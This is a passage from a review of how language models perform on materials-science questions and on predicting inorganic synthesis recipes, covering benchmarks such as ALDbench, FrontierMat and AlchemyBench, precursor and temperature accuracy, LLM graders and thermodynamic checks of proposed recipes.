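| Relevance, by difficulty | 101 of 162 (62%) | 33 of 73 (45%) | 0.016 |
| Accuracy, by difficulty | 119 of 162 (73%) | 49 of 73 (67%) | 0.350 |
| Quality, by specificity | 90 of 148 (61%) | 47 of 87 (54%) | 0.339 |
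| Specificity, by specificity | 78 of 148 (53%) | 39 of 87 (45%) | 0.280 |
| Relevance, by specificity | 88 of 148 (59%) | 46 of 87 (53%) | 0.342 |
| Accuracy, by specificity | 115 of 148 (78%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 0.007 |

The last row shows the strongest link. GPT-4o's answers received a high accuracy score in 78% of reviews for the less specific questions and 61% for the more specific ones. Difficulty made less difference to accuracy. GPT-4o seems to have been more reliable on hard questions about the principles of ALD than on easy questions about a single number.

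The p-value of 0.007 warrants some caution because the team made eight comparisons, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.00625 here, and the result narrowly misses it.

The other reason is that the test treats every review as independent, although several reviews often concern the same answer. If GPT-4o got one number badly wrong, three or four graders may have marked it down, and the test counts each of them as new evidence. A standard formula shows how much this can matter:

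effective number of reviews = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reviews, m is the average number of reviews per question, and ρ measures how similar the scores for one answer are. If ρ were 0.3, a value assumed only for illustration, 235 reviews would carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. The p-value would rise to about 0.04, before correcting for the eight comparisons.

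A link between harder or more specific questions and lower scores is still plausible. Scores were lower for those questions in all eight comparisons, although the comparisons are not independent, because the four scores tend to rise and fall together. An obvious explanation is that hundreds of papers and textbooks describe how ALD differs from other methods, but only a handful may report the growth per cycle of one oxide from one precursor at one temperature.

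### The cuprate literature

Another group of specialists tested whether models could act as guides to the large and disputed literature on the cuprates, the copper-oxide superconductors that include YBCO. Physicists have studied these materials for four decades and still don't agree on why they superconduct at such high temperatures. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, describes the test.

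In one study, twelve experts wrote 67 questions about how cuprates behave, which measurements show this behavior and what theories might explain it. The questions test knowledge of a materials literature but do not directly test knowledge of synthesis. The study is useful here because it compares models that search the web with models that work from papers chosen by experts.

The group collected 3,279 papers, made up of those cited in 15 review articles and some more recent experimental work. A language model sorted them into theory and experiment by title and abstract, and the group kept the 1,726 experimental papers.

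Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro could search the web. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, had the 1,726 papers. So did a system the group built, which could also retrieve figures. Nine experts graded the answers as bad (0), acceptable (1) or good (2) without knowing which system had written them. They judged whether an answer gave a balanced view, covered the known facts, was succinct and cited sound evidence.

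NotebookLM ranked first for balance, completeness and evidence, with a statistically significant lead over each of the other five systems on all three. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), Google's account of the study, reports that the group's own system came second overall. The group concluded that answers improve when a model draws on a curated literature.

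The detailed results support this less firmly than the ranking suggests. The custom system did not differ significantly from any of the four web systems on completeness, and the pattern of p-values suggests that it beat only Claude on evidence. It had the same papers as NotebookLM, so the papers alone can't explain why NotebookLM did better. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the custom system's simple method of finding relevant passages.

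The prompts may also have helped NotebookLM. The group instructed it to summarize the major points of view and to prefer experimental results, and the graders then marked the answers on balance and evidence. A web system with the same instructions might have scored higher. Google makes NotebookLM and employed many of the researchers, although the blind grading offers some protection against favouritism.

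All six systems handled questions with a definite answer well. For example, each gave a satisfactory numerical answer when asked at what doping a particular change occurs in the electronic structure of a lanthanum cuprate (doping adjusts the number of mobile charges in the material). Many cuprate papers discuss this number, while a growth per cycle at 200 °C can be an obscure detail, which may explain the apparent conflict with the ALDbench result.

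The systems did worse when a question required them to connect different experiments. One question asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a phase change at absolute zero as the doping varies. The experts expected ten kinds of evidence, and even the best answers covered only a few. The systems mostly found papers whose wording matched the question, and they missed some papers in the collection that didn't use the words "quantum critical point". An expert knows that a peak in the specific heat or a change in the sound velocity is relevant even if the paper doesn't use that term.

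The systems also had trouble recognizing outdated claims. NotebookLM cited early evidence about how electrons pair in one class of cuprates but didn't mention that later papers in its collection had overturned it. The same answer, though drawn from curated sources, credited neutron scattering with a result about the symmetry of the electron pairs. Neutron scattering doesn't measure that symmetry, and none of the papers cited for the result mentioned neutrons. The web systems also often cited popular articles and mixed speculation with accepted results.

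Only Perplexity and the custom system regularly supplied figures. Perplexity often chose schematic drawings from non-scientific sites. The custom system supplied figures showing real data, but it selected them largely by their captions and could not read values off a graph. Experts who tried newer models in 2025 found them better with text but still unable to retrieve the right data plots.

Guo and colleagues concluded that the systems could serve as an introduction to the field but were unsuitable for serious scholarly use without expert supervision. They also noticed that the answers sounded authoritative whether or not they were right, so a newcomer would have had little warning of errors.

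### Exam questions and textbook problems

The most widely used question sets come from teaching. MaScQA contains 650 questions from a graduate entrance examination, more than half of them multiple choice. MatSciBench has 1,340 problems from ten university textbooks. Each answer is a number or a formula that a program can mark against a key. ChemBench covers chemistry more broadly and mixes multiple-choice questions with open ones.

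MaScQA and MatSciBench contain very few questions about synthesizing new or unfamiliar materials. Yanguas-Gil counts 91 MaScQA questions on manufacturing and 35 on processing. Together these make up about a fifth of the set, and most of them are about metallurgy. MatSciBench also covers processing through metallurgy. A model can do well on both benchmarks if it can explain how steel hardens and apply a diffusion equation, even if it can't identify which precursor to use for a battery material.

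A few smaller question sets come closer. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) includes 20 multiple-choice questions on making metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Another group has written 20 open-ended questions on growing graphene. Twenty questions are too few to compare good models reliably, since each one is worth five percentage points.

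MaScQA is no longer much of a challenge, which leaves little room to tell a good model from a better one. GPT-4 scored 62% on it, but *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.8% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

MatSciBench is harder, but its scores depend heavily on how a group runs the test. *MatVerse* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 65.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 59.6% for GPT-5.2. Yet Chen and colleagues list 75.0% for the older GPT-5, a figure from MatSciBench's developers. The 15-point gap between the two OpenAI models is more likely due to differences in prompts, settings or marking than to a decline in their ability to solve textbook problems, so it is safest to compare scores only within one paper. These figures predate the GPT-6 models.

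ChemBench's results are the oldest of the three. The 2026 materials papers discuss its format but don't report a score for any current model.

### What an answer key can miss

GPT-4o answered the magnesium fluoride question by naming the hydrogen fluoride–pyridine complex as the preferred source. If the question had been multiple choice, with that complex as the correct option and water, ammonia and oxygen as the others, the model would almost certainly have earned full marks. It would also have had no chance to suggest NF₃ and SF₆.

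Multiple-choice questions would have made the other faults just as hard to see. If GPT-4o had been given four possible values for the growth per cycle of zinc oxide, it would not have had to produce its own number. Separate questions about precursors and co-reactants would have hidden its tendency to treat them as interchangeable. Yanguas-Gil similarly told the American Institute of Physics, in its *Evaluating generative AI for research using an open-ended benchmark* (2025), that tests with a fixed answer can measure accuracy but not how relevant or useful a reply would be to a researcher.

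Tests with answer keys are easier to repeat, however, because anyone can run them on a new model within hours. Tests graded by specialists are the most informative about an answer, but researchers repeat them least often because people must grade each new model's answers. ALDbench needed seven specialists, and the cuprate study needed nine to grade the answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such grading does not scale to newer models and that their results were already out of date when they wrote them up.

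Multiple-choice questions can show more of what a model knows if they allow more than one correct option. FrontierMat has 330 problems drawn from recent research on composites, electronic materials and other engineering materials, and 232 of them allow this. Each problem describes a real study and asks what the researchers found. A model earns half a mark if it selects only some of the correct options, but nothing if it selects a wrong one.

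GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% on FrontierMat, the highest of the general-purpose models tested. Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a version they had trained further on materials papers. The two scored almost the same on MaScQA, a set of entrance examination questions (94.8% and 94.9%), but on FrontierMat the original scored 36.7% and the retrained version 55.4%.

Among the wrong answers to problems with several correct options, 83% included an outcome that the study did not support, and 49% included every correct option plus at least one unsupported one. GPT-4o's answer about magnesium fluoride similarly listed two genuine fluorine sources and two that only sounded right.

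GPT-6 Astra added unsupported options to an otherwise complete answer in 19% of these problems, compared with 35% to 49% for the other four general-purpose models, but it left out correct options in 30% of them. A chemist would probably prefer omissions to unsupported additions in a list of precursors, since missing an option does less harm than running an experiment with an unsupported one.

### Evidence on newer models

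Nobody appears to have published an expert-graded rerun of ALDbench with a 2026 model. Yanguas-Gil's August 2026 review discusses the GPT-4o results but no later ones. The cuprate study does not appear to have been repeated either. Current models may no longer recommend SF₆ for magnesium fluoride. When Yanguas-Gil and other colleagues had models operate an ALD reactor, o3 and GPT-5 identified the right process far more often than GPT-4o did.

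For laboratory questions, the nearest substitute uses models as graders. *LabOPBench* (2026) is mainly about organic chemistry but includes 92 questions on materials science. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each marked the answers of eight models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 58% from GPT-5.5 and 61% from Gemini, and the lowest scores were 41% and 42% respectively. Gemini gave every model a higher mark than GPT-5.5 did, by up to five points. The graders' preferences therefore affect the result here too, and a grader may miss errors that come from a misconception it shares with the model it is marking.

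The best evidence on whether models still struggle with precise questions comes from tests on alloys. *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and model configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 tasks. In a typical task, a model must predict an alloy's final state from its composition and treatment. The models answered from memory, without searching.

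The models scored between 92% and 99% on tasks that supplied the numbers and asked for a calculation, but between 23% and 31% on tasks that asked them to predict a value for a particular alloy after a given treatment. These predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, depending on the model.

One task concerned an alloy of iron, cobalt, chromium and vanadium that researchers had rolled to a fifth of its thickness and then heated at 750 °C for five minutes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 all correctly predicted that almost all of the alloy would change to one crystal structure. Their predictions differed on how much of it would recrystallize, meaning that new grains would replace the deformed ones. The measured value was 57.8%, while Astra predicted 50%, Sol 25% and Fable 80%. Astra's figure would be useful for planning the heat treatment, but Sol's would suggest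 heating for much too long and Fable's would suggest not heating for long enough.

A model can also give a plausible number while misunderstanding the problem. In another task, a model had to predict a temperature correction for each of four alloy compositions. The correct values were +61, +55, +36 and +5 kelvin. DeepSeek Pro answered −40 kelvin for all four. The size of that answer was close to the correct average, but the sign was wrong, and the model missed that the correction depends on composition.

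The answers also varied between attempts. Dong and colleagues asked some questions three times and compared the spread of the answers with the error they allowed for full marks. The typical spread was 4.6 times the allowed error for GPT-6 Astra and five times for Claude Opus 5.5.

The models explained mechanisms much better than they predicted numbers. Astra and Fable correctly described how titanium carbide particles, added to strengthen an aluminium alloy, hinder the movement of grain boundaries. The clusters of particles were 6 micrometres apart on average, but Fable estimated 2 micrometres and Astra 0.5. No model got both the mechanism and the prediction right in more than four of the 136 tasks that asked for both. The grading was strict, since every number had to receive full marks. An alloy specialist working from memory would also miss many of these values, but would be more likely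 than the models to say that they need to be looked up or measured.

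## Suggesting precursors and temperatures for materials already made

If someone has already made a material, researchers can test a model against the published recipe. They give the model the material's formula, ask for precursors and heating temperatures, and compare its answer with the paper. Software can do the comparing, so a test can cover a thousand materials. The results need careful interpretation because a recipe that differs from the published one may still work, and a model may have produced a matching answer from memory.

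### Scoring a recipe by hand

A model usually returns several sets of precursors, ranked from most to least likely. Under exact match, a set counts as correct only if it contains all the published precursors and no others. Top-1 accuracy is the share of targets for which the model's first set is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its first five sets is correct. For temperatures, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction:

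mean absolute error = (|error₁| + |error₂| + … + |errorₙ|) ÷ n

Suppose a paper gives a recipe for lithium cobalt oxide (LiCoO₂), a battery cathode, and a model answers as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the recipe | Published | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors, rank 1 | Li₂CO₃, Co₃O₄ | LiOH, Co₃O₄ | No match |
| Precursors, rank 2 | Li₂CO₃, Co₃O₄ | Li₂CO₃, CoO | No match |
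| Precursors, rank 3 | Li₂CO₃, Co₃O₄ | Li₂CO₃, Co₃O₄ | Match |
| Calcination | 600 °C | 650 °C | Error of 50 °C |
| Sintering | 900 °C | 820 °C | Error of 80 °C |

The model gets no credit for top-1 and full credit for top-3 and top-5, though a chemist might be happy with its first suggestion. In a preprint from June 2025, Prein and colleagues showed ten precursor sets that GPT-4.1 had proposed for this compound and marked lithium hydroxide with Co₃O₄ as valid. They rejected all three sets containing Co₂O₃. They also rejected CoO with lithium hydroxide but accepted CoO with lithium carbonate and with lithium oxide, so even a specialist's list of valid routes can be hard to follow.

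An average error can hide a few very bad predictions. If a model misses four temperatures by 20, 40, 50 and 290 °C, its mean absolute error is 100 °C, but three of the predictions are useful and one would ruin the sample. Many papers also report the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight by squaring the errors before averaging them. In this example it is 149 °C.

### What general models recall

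Prein and colleagues tested how well seven general-purpose models from early 2025 could suggest precursors for 1,000 reactions and temperatures for another 1,000 recipes. They did not say how many precursors each reaction needed. The errors in the table are mean absolute errors.

| Model | Top-1 | Top-5 | Sintering error | Calcination error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.8% | 66.1% | 105 °C | 126 °C |
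| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 53.5% | 63.7% | 106 °C | 132 °C |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.1% | 64.2% | 103 °C | 136 °C |
| Grok 3 mini | 52.2% | 66.8% | 131 °C | 152 °C |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 52.0% | 61.7% | 114 °C | 137 °C |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4% | 62.0% | 101 °C | 127 °C |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 50.7% | 58.0% | 132 °C | 143 °C |

With 1,000 reactions, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the differences in the top-1 column mean little. The models differ more clearly on temperatures. Grok 3 mini was among the best at suggesting precursors but among the worst at suggesting temperatures.

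The published statistics imply that a model that always predicted the average temperature would have a root-mean-square error of about 233 °C for sintering and 220 °C for calcination. The best models had errors of 142 °C and 174 °C, so their predictions are evidently much better than the average for sintering, but only somewhat better for calcination.

Some of the calcination error may be unavoidable. Prein and colleagues cite a study in which an extra hour of ball milling lowered the calcination temperature of barium titanate by more than 100 °C. The test data do not include how fine the powder was, so no model could account for it.

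The team merged the ranked lists from GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 3 mini by giving each precursor set the best rank it had in any list. This raised top-5 accuracy to 70.7% but lowered top-1 accuracy to 52.3%. Averaging the temperatures from three models reduced the errors slightly, to 96 °C for sintering and 123 °C for calcination.

Researchers compared 24 published recipes for barium titanate with 24 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which clustered tightly around one temperature. When they instead took eight answers from each of three models, the temperatures were spread more like those in the literature and included a group of sintering temperatures near 1,200 °C. A chemist who asks one model the same question repeatedly may therefore think the workable range is narrower than it is.

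Newer models name the published precursors more often. *MSP-LLM* (Noh, Na and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompt with 40 examples on a different selection of recipes. GPT-5.1 had a top-1 accuracy of 67% and a top-5 accuracy of 83%, compared with 62% and 74% for GPT-4o. The group had removed recipes with rare precursors, which made the test easier and raised both models' scores. The group did not ask these models for temperatures, and GPT-5.1 is older than the GPT-6 models.

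### Training a smaller program on generated recipes

Because the text-mined collections are small, Prein and colleagues tried to enlarge them with recipes written by a language model. They selected 10,000 varied compositions from a database of compounds already synthesized. GPT-4.1 removed those that need other methods, such as growth from solution, and proposed three precursor sets, with temperatures, for each of the rest. After the team discarded incomplete recipes and those with implausibly low temperatures, 28,548 remained. Nobody tried them in a laboratory, and the team warns against treating them as real procedures.

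The team trained SyntMTE, a much smaller neural network that predicts only calcination and sintering temperatures, first on the generated recipes and then on published ones. In the June 2025 preprint, its mean absolute errors were 73 °C for sintering and 98 °C for calcination, better than those of the general models. In the journal version of November 2025, the errors were larger, at 135 °C and 154 °C.

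The most likely reason is that the test was stricter. For the journal version, the team trained SyntMTE on recipes published up to 2014 and tested it on recipes published after 2016, so that it could not score well just by having a near copy of a test recipe in its training data. The general models had no such date limit and had probably been trained on many of the test recipes, so their smaller errors do not show that they are better at prediction.

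The generated recipes improved SyntMTE only modestly. Without them, its errors were 141 °C and 160 °C, and a standard decision-tree program did about as well. With the generated recipes alone, the errors were 149 °C and 170 °C, which is surprisingly good for a program that was not trained directly on any published recipes. But GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on papers from after 2016, so some information from the test period may have reached SyntMTE through the generated recipes.

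Prein and colleagues also tried SyntMTE on a practical problem, lowering the sintering temperature of Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂ (LLZO). LLZO conducts lithium well in its cubic crystal form, but manufacturers usually have to sinter it above 1,050 °C, which is expensive. Small amounts of other elements, called dopants, can stabilize the cubic form and lower this temperature. The team collected 40 published recipes for doped LLZO, kept LLZO compounds out of the training data, and tested whether SyntMTE could identify which dopants allow sintering at lower temperatures.

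SyntMTE reproduced the main trend. Chemists sinter tantalum-doped LLZO at 1,100 to 1,150 °C, and SyntMTE predicted roughly 1,060 to 1,200 °C. Bismuth lowers the temperature to about 900 °C, and the model predicted 880 to 980 °C. Its prediction for iron was also close, but its prediction for gadolinium was much too optimistic. With errors of this size, SyntMTE could help a chemist choose which dopants to try first, but the chemist would still need experiments to find the right furnace setting. The bismuth result deserves some caution because the team's list of excluded dopants includes aluminium, gallium, tantalum, niobium and tungsten, but not bismuth.

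### Fine-tuning on published recipes

Another approach is to train the language model itself on recipes. In *Large Language Models for Inorganic Synthesis Predictions*, Kim, Jung and Schrier (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose precursors and to judge whether a compound can be made. The models matched and sometimes beat programs designed for these tasks, and they took little time, money or expertise to prepare. According to ChemistryViews' *Can Large Language Models Predict Inorganic Syntheses?*, the researchers cautioned that a model trained on statistical patterns may do poorly on new or rare reactions.

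Song, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large Language Model All You Need to Predict the Synthesizability*, fine-tuned Llama models with eight billion parameters or fewer, small enough for a university group to train. They first tried to predict precursors from crystal structures, but only 3,650 recipes came with a usable structure, and the model predicted the published precursors for 42% of solid-state targets. When they used chemical formulas instead, they had 31,780 examples and accuracy rose to 80.2%, but accuracy for synthesis from solution was only 39.7%.

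Accuracy depended strongly on how many elements the target contained:

| Elements in the target | Published precursors named exactly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% |
| 3 | 91.4% |
| 4 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 68.4% |
| 6 | 56.8% |
| 7 | 50.0% |

This is partly because every extra element adds another chance to differ from the paper. When the model chose the right number of precursors but got some wrong, it usually got only one wrong. A chemist could often correct such an answer, but it scores zero under exact match.

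Noh and colleagues also predicted the order of operations. They described every procedure using seven types of step: mixing, drying, heating, sintering, annealing, quenching and shaping. A typical answer is to mix, heat, mix again, shape and sinter. They fine-tuned two small models on 10,851 published recipes, one to choose precursors and the other to list the steps.

For formulas not in the training data, the better of their two versions predicted precursors with a top-1 accuracy of 73% and a top-5 accuracy of 94%. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of this accuracy. The group also taught its models to name the class of material, such as oxide or sulfide, before choosing precursors, but in a separate test this raised top-1 accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

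The synthesis steps were much harder to predict. A model given the formula and the published precursors produced the exact published sequence in one of its ten attempts only 31% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so for about 2% of targets, and the smaller, older GPT-4o-mini for 8%. Chemists divide up and describe the same work in different ways, so a model that has learned this dataset's conventions has an advantage over one that has seen only a few examples. GPT-5.1's lower score seems unlikely to reflect weaker knowledge of ceramics.

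Noh and colleagues got their best results by making the model restate the precursors before listing the steps. To test whether the model was using the precursors, they replaced every carbonate in 603 test cases with the corresponding oxide. Carbonates often need an extra heating step to drive off carbon dioxide, so the model should list fewer heating steps after the swap. The number fell by only 10% when the model restated the precursors and by only 4% when it did not.

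The fine-tuned models succeeded for 7% of unseen formulas on the first attempt and 23% within ten attempts when both the precursors and the whole sequence of steps had to match. A looser rule that accepted about 80% overlap in both parts, regardless of the order of the steps, raised these figures to 21% and 56%. The predictions were the same, so the change of rule alone raised the apparent success rate by a factor of two to three.

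The group then passed the plans to an existing program that adds temperatures and times. Its average errors were 135 °C and 6.7 hours. For one lead-containing compound, the program suggested a final firing at 786 °C, compared with 650 °C in the paper. Lead oxide evaporates at high temperatures, so an error that is harmless for many oxides could spoil this compound.

### What 98.6% accuracy measures

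The most impressive result in this literature is the 98.6% accuracy of another model that Song and colleagues trained. It judges synthesizability, meaning whether anyone can make a proposed crystal at all. To train and test it, the group needed examples of crystals that chemists can and cannot make.

The positive examples were 70,120 structures from a database of experimentally observed crystals. Because published failures are scarce, Song's group drew the negative examples from about 1.4 million theoretical structures. They scored these with an earlier program by Jang and colleagues, which was trained on known compounds and on structures with no reported synthesis, and which gives low scores to structures unlike the known compounds. The group labelled the 80,000 lowest-scoring structures, all below 0.104, as impossible to make, although probably nobody had tried to make most of them.

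The language model therefore learned to reproduce another program's verdict. The published figures show how closely the labels follow that program. Of the positive examples, 98.3% scored above 0.104, while by construction every negative example scored below it. A one-line rule that compares the old score with 0.104 would thus label 99.2% of the 150,120 structures correctly, slightly better than the language model. (The paper gives the total as 140,120, but the two groups add up to 150,120, which also fits the size of its training set.)

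The selection also made the task easier, because Song's group left structures with middling scores out of the negative examples. These structures are more likely to resemble the plausible compounds that a chemist needs help with, such as those that calculations place on or near the convex hull.

In another comparison, the group reported 97.7% accuracy for its model and much lower figures for calculated stability. This accuracy was only the share of already-made crystals that each method accepted, so a program that accepted every crystal would have scored 100%.

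Failed experiments make a better test, but few are available. Kim, Jung and Schrier later studied crystal structures in *Explainable Synthesizability Prediction of Inorganic Crystal Polymorphs Using Large Language Models* (2025). According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review, their models rejected twelve hypothetical compounds that calculations had found stable but that chemists had tried and failed to make. This is the right kind of evidence, because predictions based on stability alone would have been wrong. But twelve is a small sample, and since all of them were failures, a program that rejected every compound would have done just as well.

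### A language model as the grader

Exact match cannot judge a full written procedure, because two chemists might describe the same step in different words. AlchemyBench, the benchmark in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, uses a language model to grade such answers. Its developers collected 28,685 open-access papers and used GPT-4o to extract 17,667 recipes, covering solid-state synthesis, vapor deposition, synthesis in hot pressurized water and other methods. Eight experts checked a sample of only ten recipes, although the developers describe the recipes as expert-verified. The experts gave the sample an average of 4.7 out of 5 for correctness and 4.2 for completeness.

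In each test, a model receives the target, the method and the intended use, and must predict the raw materials with their quantities, the equipment, the procedure, and the measurements that would confirm success and their likely results. The grader receives the published recipe and scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as whether the materials are suitable and whether a laboratory could carry out the procedure. With GPT-4o as the grader, GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.2 to 3.4, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 3.8 to 3.9.

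Human grading took 23 minutes per answer, so an automatic grader would save a great deal of work if its marks were reliable. The AlchemyBench team had its eight experts grade 20 answers and compared their overall scores with the grader's. On a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one, the version of GPT-4o used as the grader scored 0.61 with all eight experts and 0.80 with the three most confident. Measures that count shared words did no better than chance.

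These correlations are encouraging but imprecise. With only 20 answers, a measured correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.8. The experts were mostly master's students, and the three most confident specialized in transparent electrodes, electrospinning (a way of making fine fibres) and two-dimensional materials, a narrow range of expertise for judging every kind of synthesis.

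A later version of GPT-4o also failed to match the experts on the most practical question, whether a laboratory could carry out the procedure. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.04 with theirs. The eight experts did not agree with one another about this either, although the three confident ones did. A high overall score from the grader may therefore mean that a recipe has suitable ingredients and reads well, but it is poor evidence that the recipe would work.

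*A chemically-aware validation framework for benchmarking large language models* scores the outline of a plan separately from its details. Its fine-tuned models produced chemically plausible outlines but had much more trouble with exact experimental settings. This fits the pattern in the temperature tests, where a model can choose sensible precursors and still miss the firing temperature by more than 100 °C.

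### Workable answers and remembered ones

Scoring by exact match can understate a model's ability. For the superconductor YBCO, a model would usually score a point for suggesting barium carbonate, the popular choice, and nothing for suggesting barium peroxide, which works faster. More forgiving measures can raise the score considerably. *Large Language Model-Guided Prediction Toward Quantum Materials Synthesis* (2024) reports an accuracy just under 80% after conventional fine-tuning and around 90% with a score that gives credit for similar chemical formulas.

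Noh's group checked whether the precursors suggested by its fine-tuned models made basic chemical sense. In more than 99% of cases, the first suggested set supplied all the elements in the target and allowed a balanced equation. These two checks catch absurd answers but are little help in predicting whether the reaction will go as planned. For example, the usual precursors for barium titanate pass both checks but can leave unreacted powder and BaTi₂O₅.

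Contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training text, makes the model look better than it is. Most text-mined recipes come from papers that have been available for years, so a general model may have been trained on the paper that supplies the answer. This hardly matters to a chemist who wants a standard recipe, since a model that reproduces the literature well is useful. But it makes the score an unreliable guide to how the model will do on a material that nobody has made.

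Keeping test formulas out of the training data only partly solves the problem. It has no effect on GPT-5.1, which learned from its own collection of text long before Noh's group split the recipes. It may not be strict enough for the fine-tuned models, because they did slightly better on unseen formulas (73%) than on a random selection (71%). Many targets are close variants of each other. For example, La₁.₂Ca₁.₈Mn₂O₇ and a version with a little more calcium have different formulas but need the same precursors.

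Testing a model on papers published after its training data ends reduces the risk that it has already seen the answers. AlchemyBench uses recipes published from 2024 onwards, and the models in its original study were trained on text up to October 2023. But developers train new models on newer text, so a 2026 model may have been trained on every paper in the test.

### Using thermodynamics when there is no match

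If a model suggests precursors that no paper has used for the target, a chemist can still calculate whether the reaction looks favourable. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, worked out what values to expect from successful recipes. They used a number called Γ (gamma), which McDermott and colleagues had introduced:

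Γ = w₀ΔG + w₁C₁ + w₂C₂

ΔG is the energy change of the reaction that forms the target, and C₁ is the primary competition from other reactions. C₂, the secondary competition, measures how readily the finished target reacts with leftover precursors. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ set how much each term counts. A lower Γ means the precursors are more likely to produce the target cleanly.

Γ depends on the recipe, whereas the energy above the convex hull depends only on the compound. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ lie almost equally far above the hull, at 31 and 33 meV per atom, but Γ for their published recipes is 102 meV per atom for LaNb₃O₉ and 40 for LaGaO₃. The oxides of lanthanum and niobium tend strongly to form LaNbO₄ instead of LaNb₃O₉, while LaGaO₃ has only weak competitors.

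Schlesinger and colleagues calculated Γ for 2,495 published reactions that produce oxides of two metals and found that it was at most 100 meV per atom in 92% of them. A chemist could therefore calculate Γ for an unfamiliar recipe from a model and treat a value well above 100 meV per atom as a warning. A low value would be a reason to consider the recipe even though no paper reports it.

However, only 41% of the published reactions used the precursors with the lowest possible Γ, and another 22% came within 20 meV per atom of it. Counting only the lowest-Γ precursors as correct would therefore mark most successful recipes wrong. Cost, safety and ease of handling also influence what chemists use, and several precursor sets may work almost equally well.

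Schlesinger and colleagues used Γ to examine four other programs that assess synthesizability, but they have not yet applied it to recipes from language models. Of the 2,673 oxides they tested, all from a generative program, only 16% lay within 100 meV per atom of the hull and had a possible recipe with Γ below 100. Three of the four programs classified between 50% and 77% of the oxides as synthesizable, and the fourth, SynthNN, classified 14%. Although SynthNN's figure was closest to 16%, it was not necessarily the most accurate, because it also rejected three-quarters of the oxides that were fully stable according to calculations.

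One of the permissive programs uses the approach by Jang and colleagues that supplied the negative examples for Song's language model. It predicted that 39% of the oxides more than 200 meV per atom above the hull could be made, although a successful synthesis there would be exceptional. Song and colleagues chose their negative examples only from the lowest scores, which may be more reliable, but a language model trained on such a program's output can also learn its mistakes.

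The current calculation of Γ handles only two solid precursors and no solid by-products, so it excludes exchange reactions and the usual three-powder recipe for YBCO. It also doesn't account for how fast atoms move, so even an extended version might miss the main advantage of barium peroxide in making YBCO, which is a faster reaction.

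## Judging recipes for materials never made before

Only an experiment can show whether a recipe works for a material that nobody has made. Judgments made without an experiment are uncertain. Schlesinger and colleagues tested four programs that predict whether a compound can be synthesized. Each program correctly classified roughly 80 to 90% of the compounds chemists had already made, but all four agreed on only about 14% of the hypothetical oxides.

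In 2026, van Tilborg and colleagues at Altrove, a Paris company that makes new inorganic materials, published measured results that include failed syntheses. They fired eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions, then asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, which recipes would give the purer product.

### 240 attempts on eight oxides

Altrove calls the targets M1 to M8. Nobody outside the company has reported M1, M2 or M3, and their formulas remain secret so that future models cannot learn the answers. M5 and M6 have one to three published reports each, while M7 and M8 have many. M7 is Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, the only target the team named. M4 has a well-known disordered form and an unreported ordered form. Diffraction could not reliably tell the two apart, so the team left M4 out when comparing known and new targets.

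For each target, the team kept the precursors and their amounts the same. The 30 recipes differed mainly in peak temperature, holding time, number of firing steps and furnace atmosphere. Milling also varied but had little effect. Seven samples fused to their crucibles, evaporated or were lost, which left 233 measured purities. Every target failed completely under at least one set of conditions. The best recipe for M5 gave a pure product, but M1 never exceeded 41% purity and M2 never exceeded 27%.

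The ranking test used 229 of these recipes, which form 3,170 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair twice, with the order of the recipes swapped the second time, and had to pick the better recipe each time. The team scored only the 2,795 pairs in which the purities differed, because neither answer could be right for the other 375. A pair earned one point if both answers were right and half a point if only one was. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.72 points per pair, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

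Probably no judge could have achieved a perfect score. The team ran each recipe once and counted every difference in purity, even those smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Some of the "right" answers might change if the team repeated the experiments, especially for M2, whose purities are all close together.

### Turning choices into a ranking

A chemist wants to know which recipe to try first, so the team converted the pairwise choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each recipe a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of recipe i beating recipe j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

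P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two equally strong recipes each have a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises the stronger recipe's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

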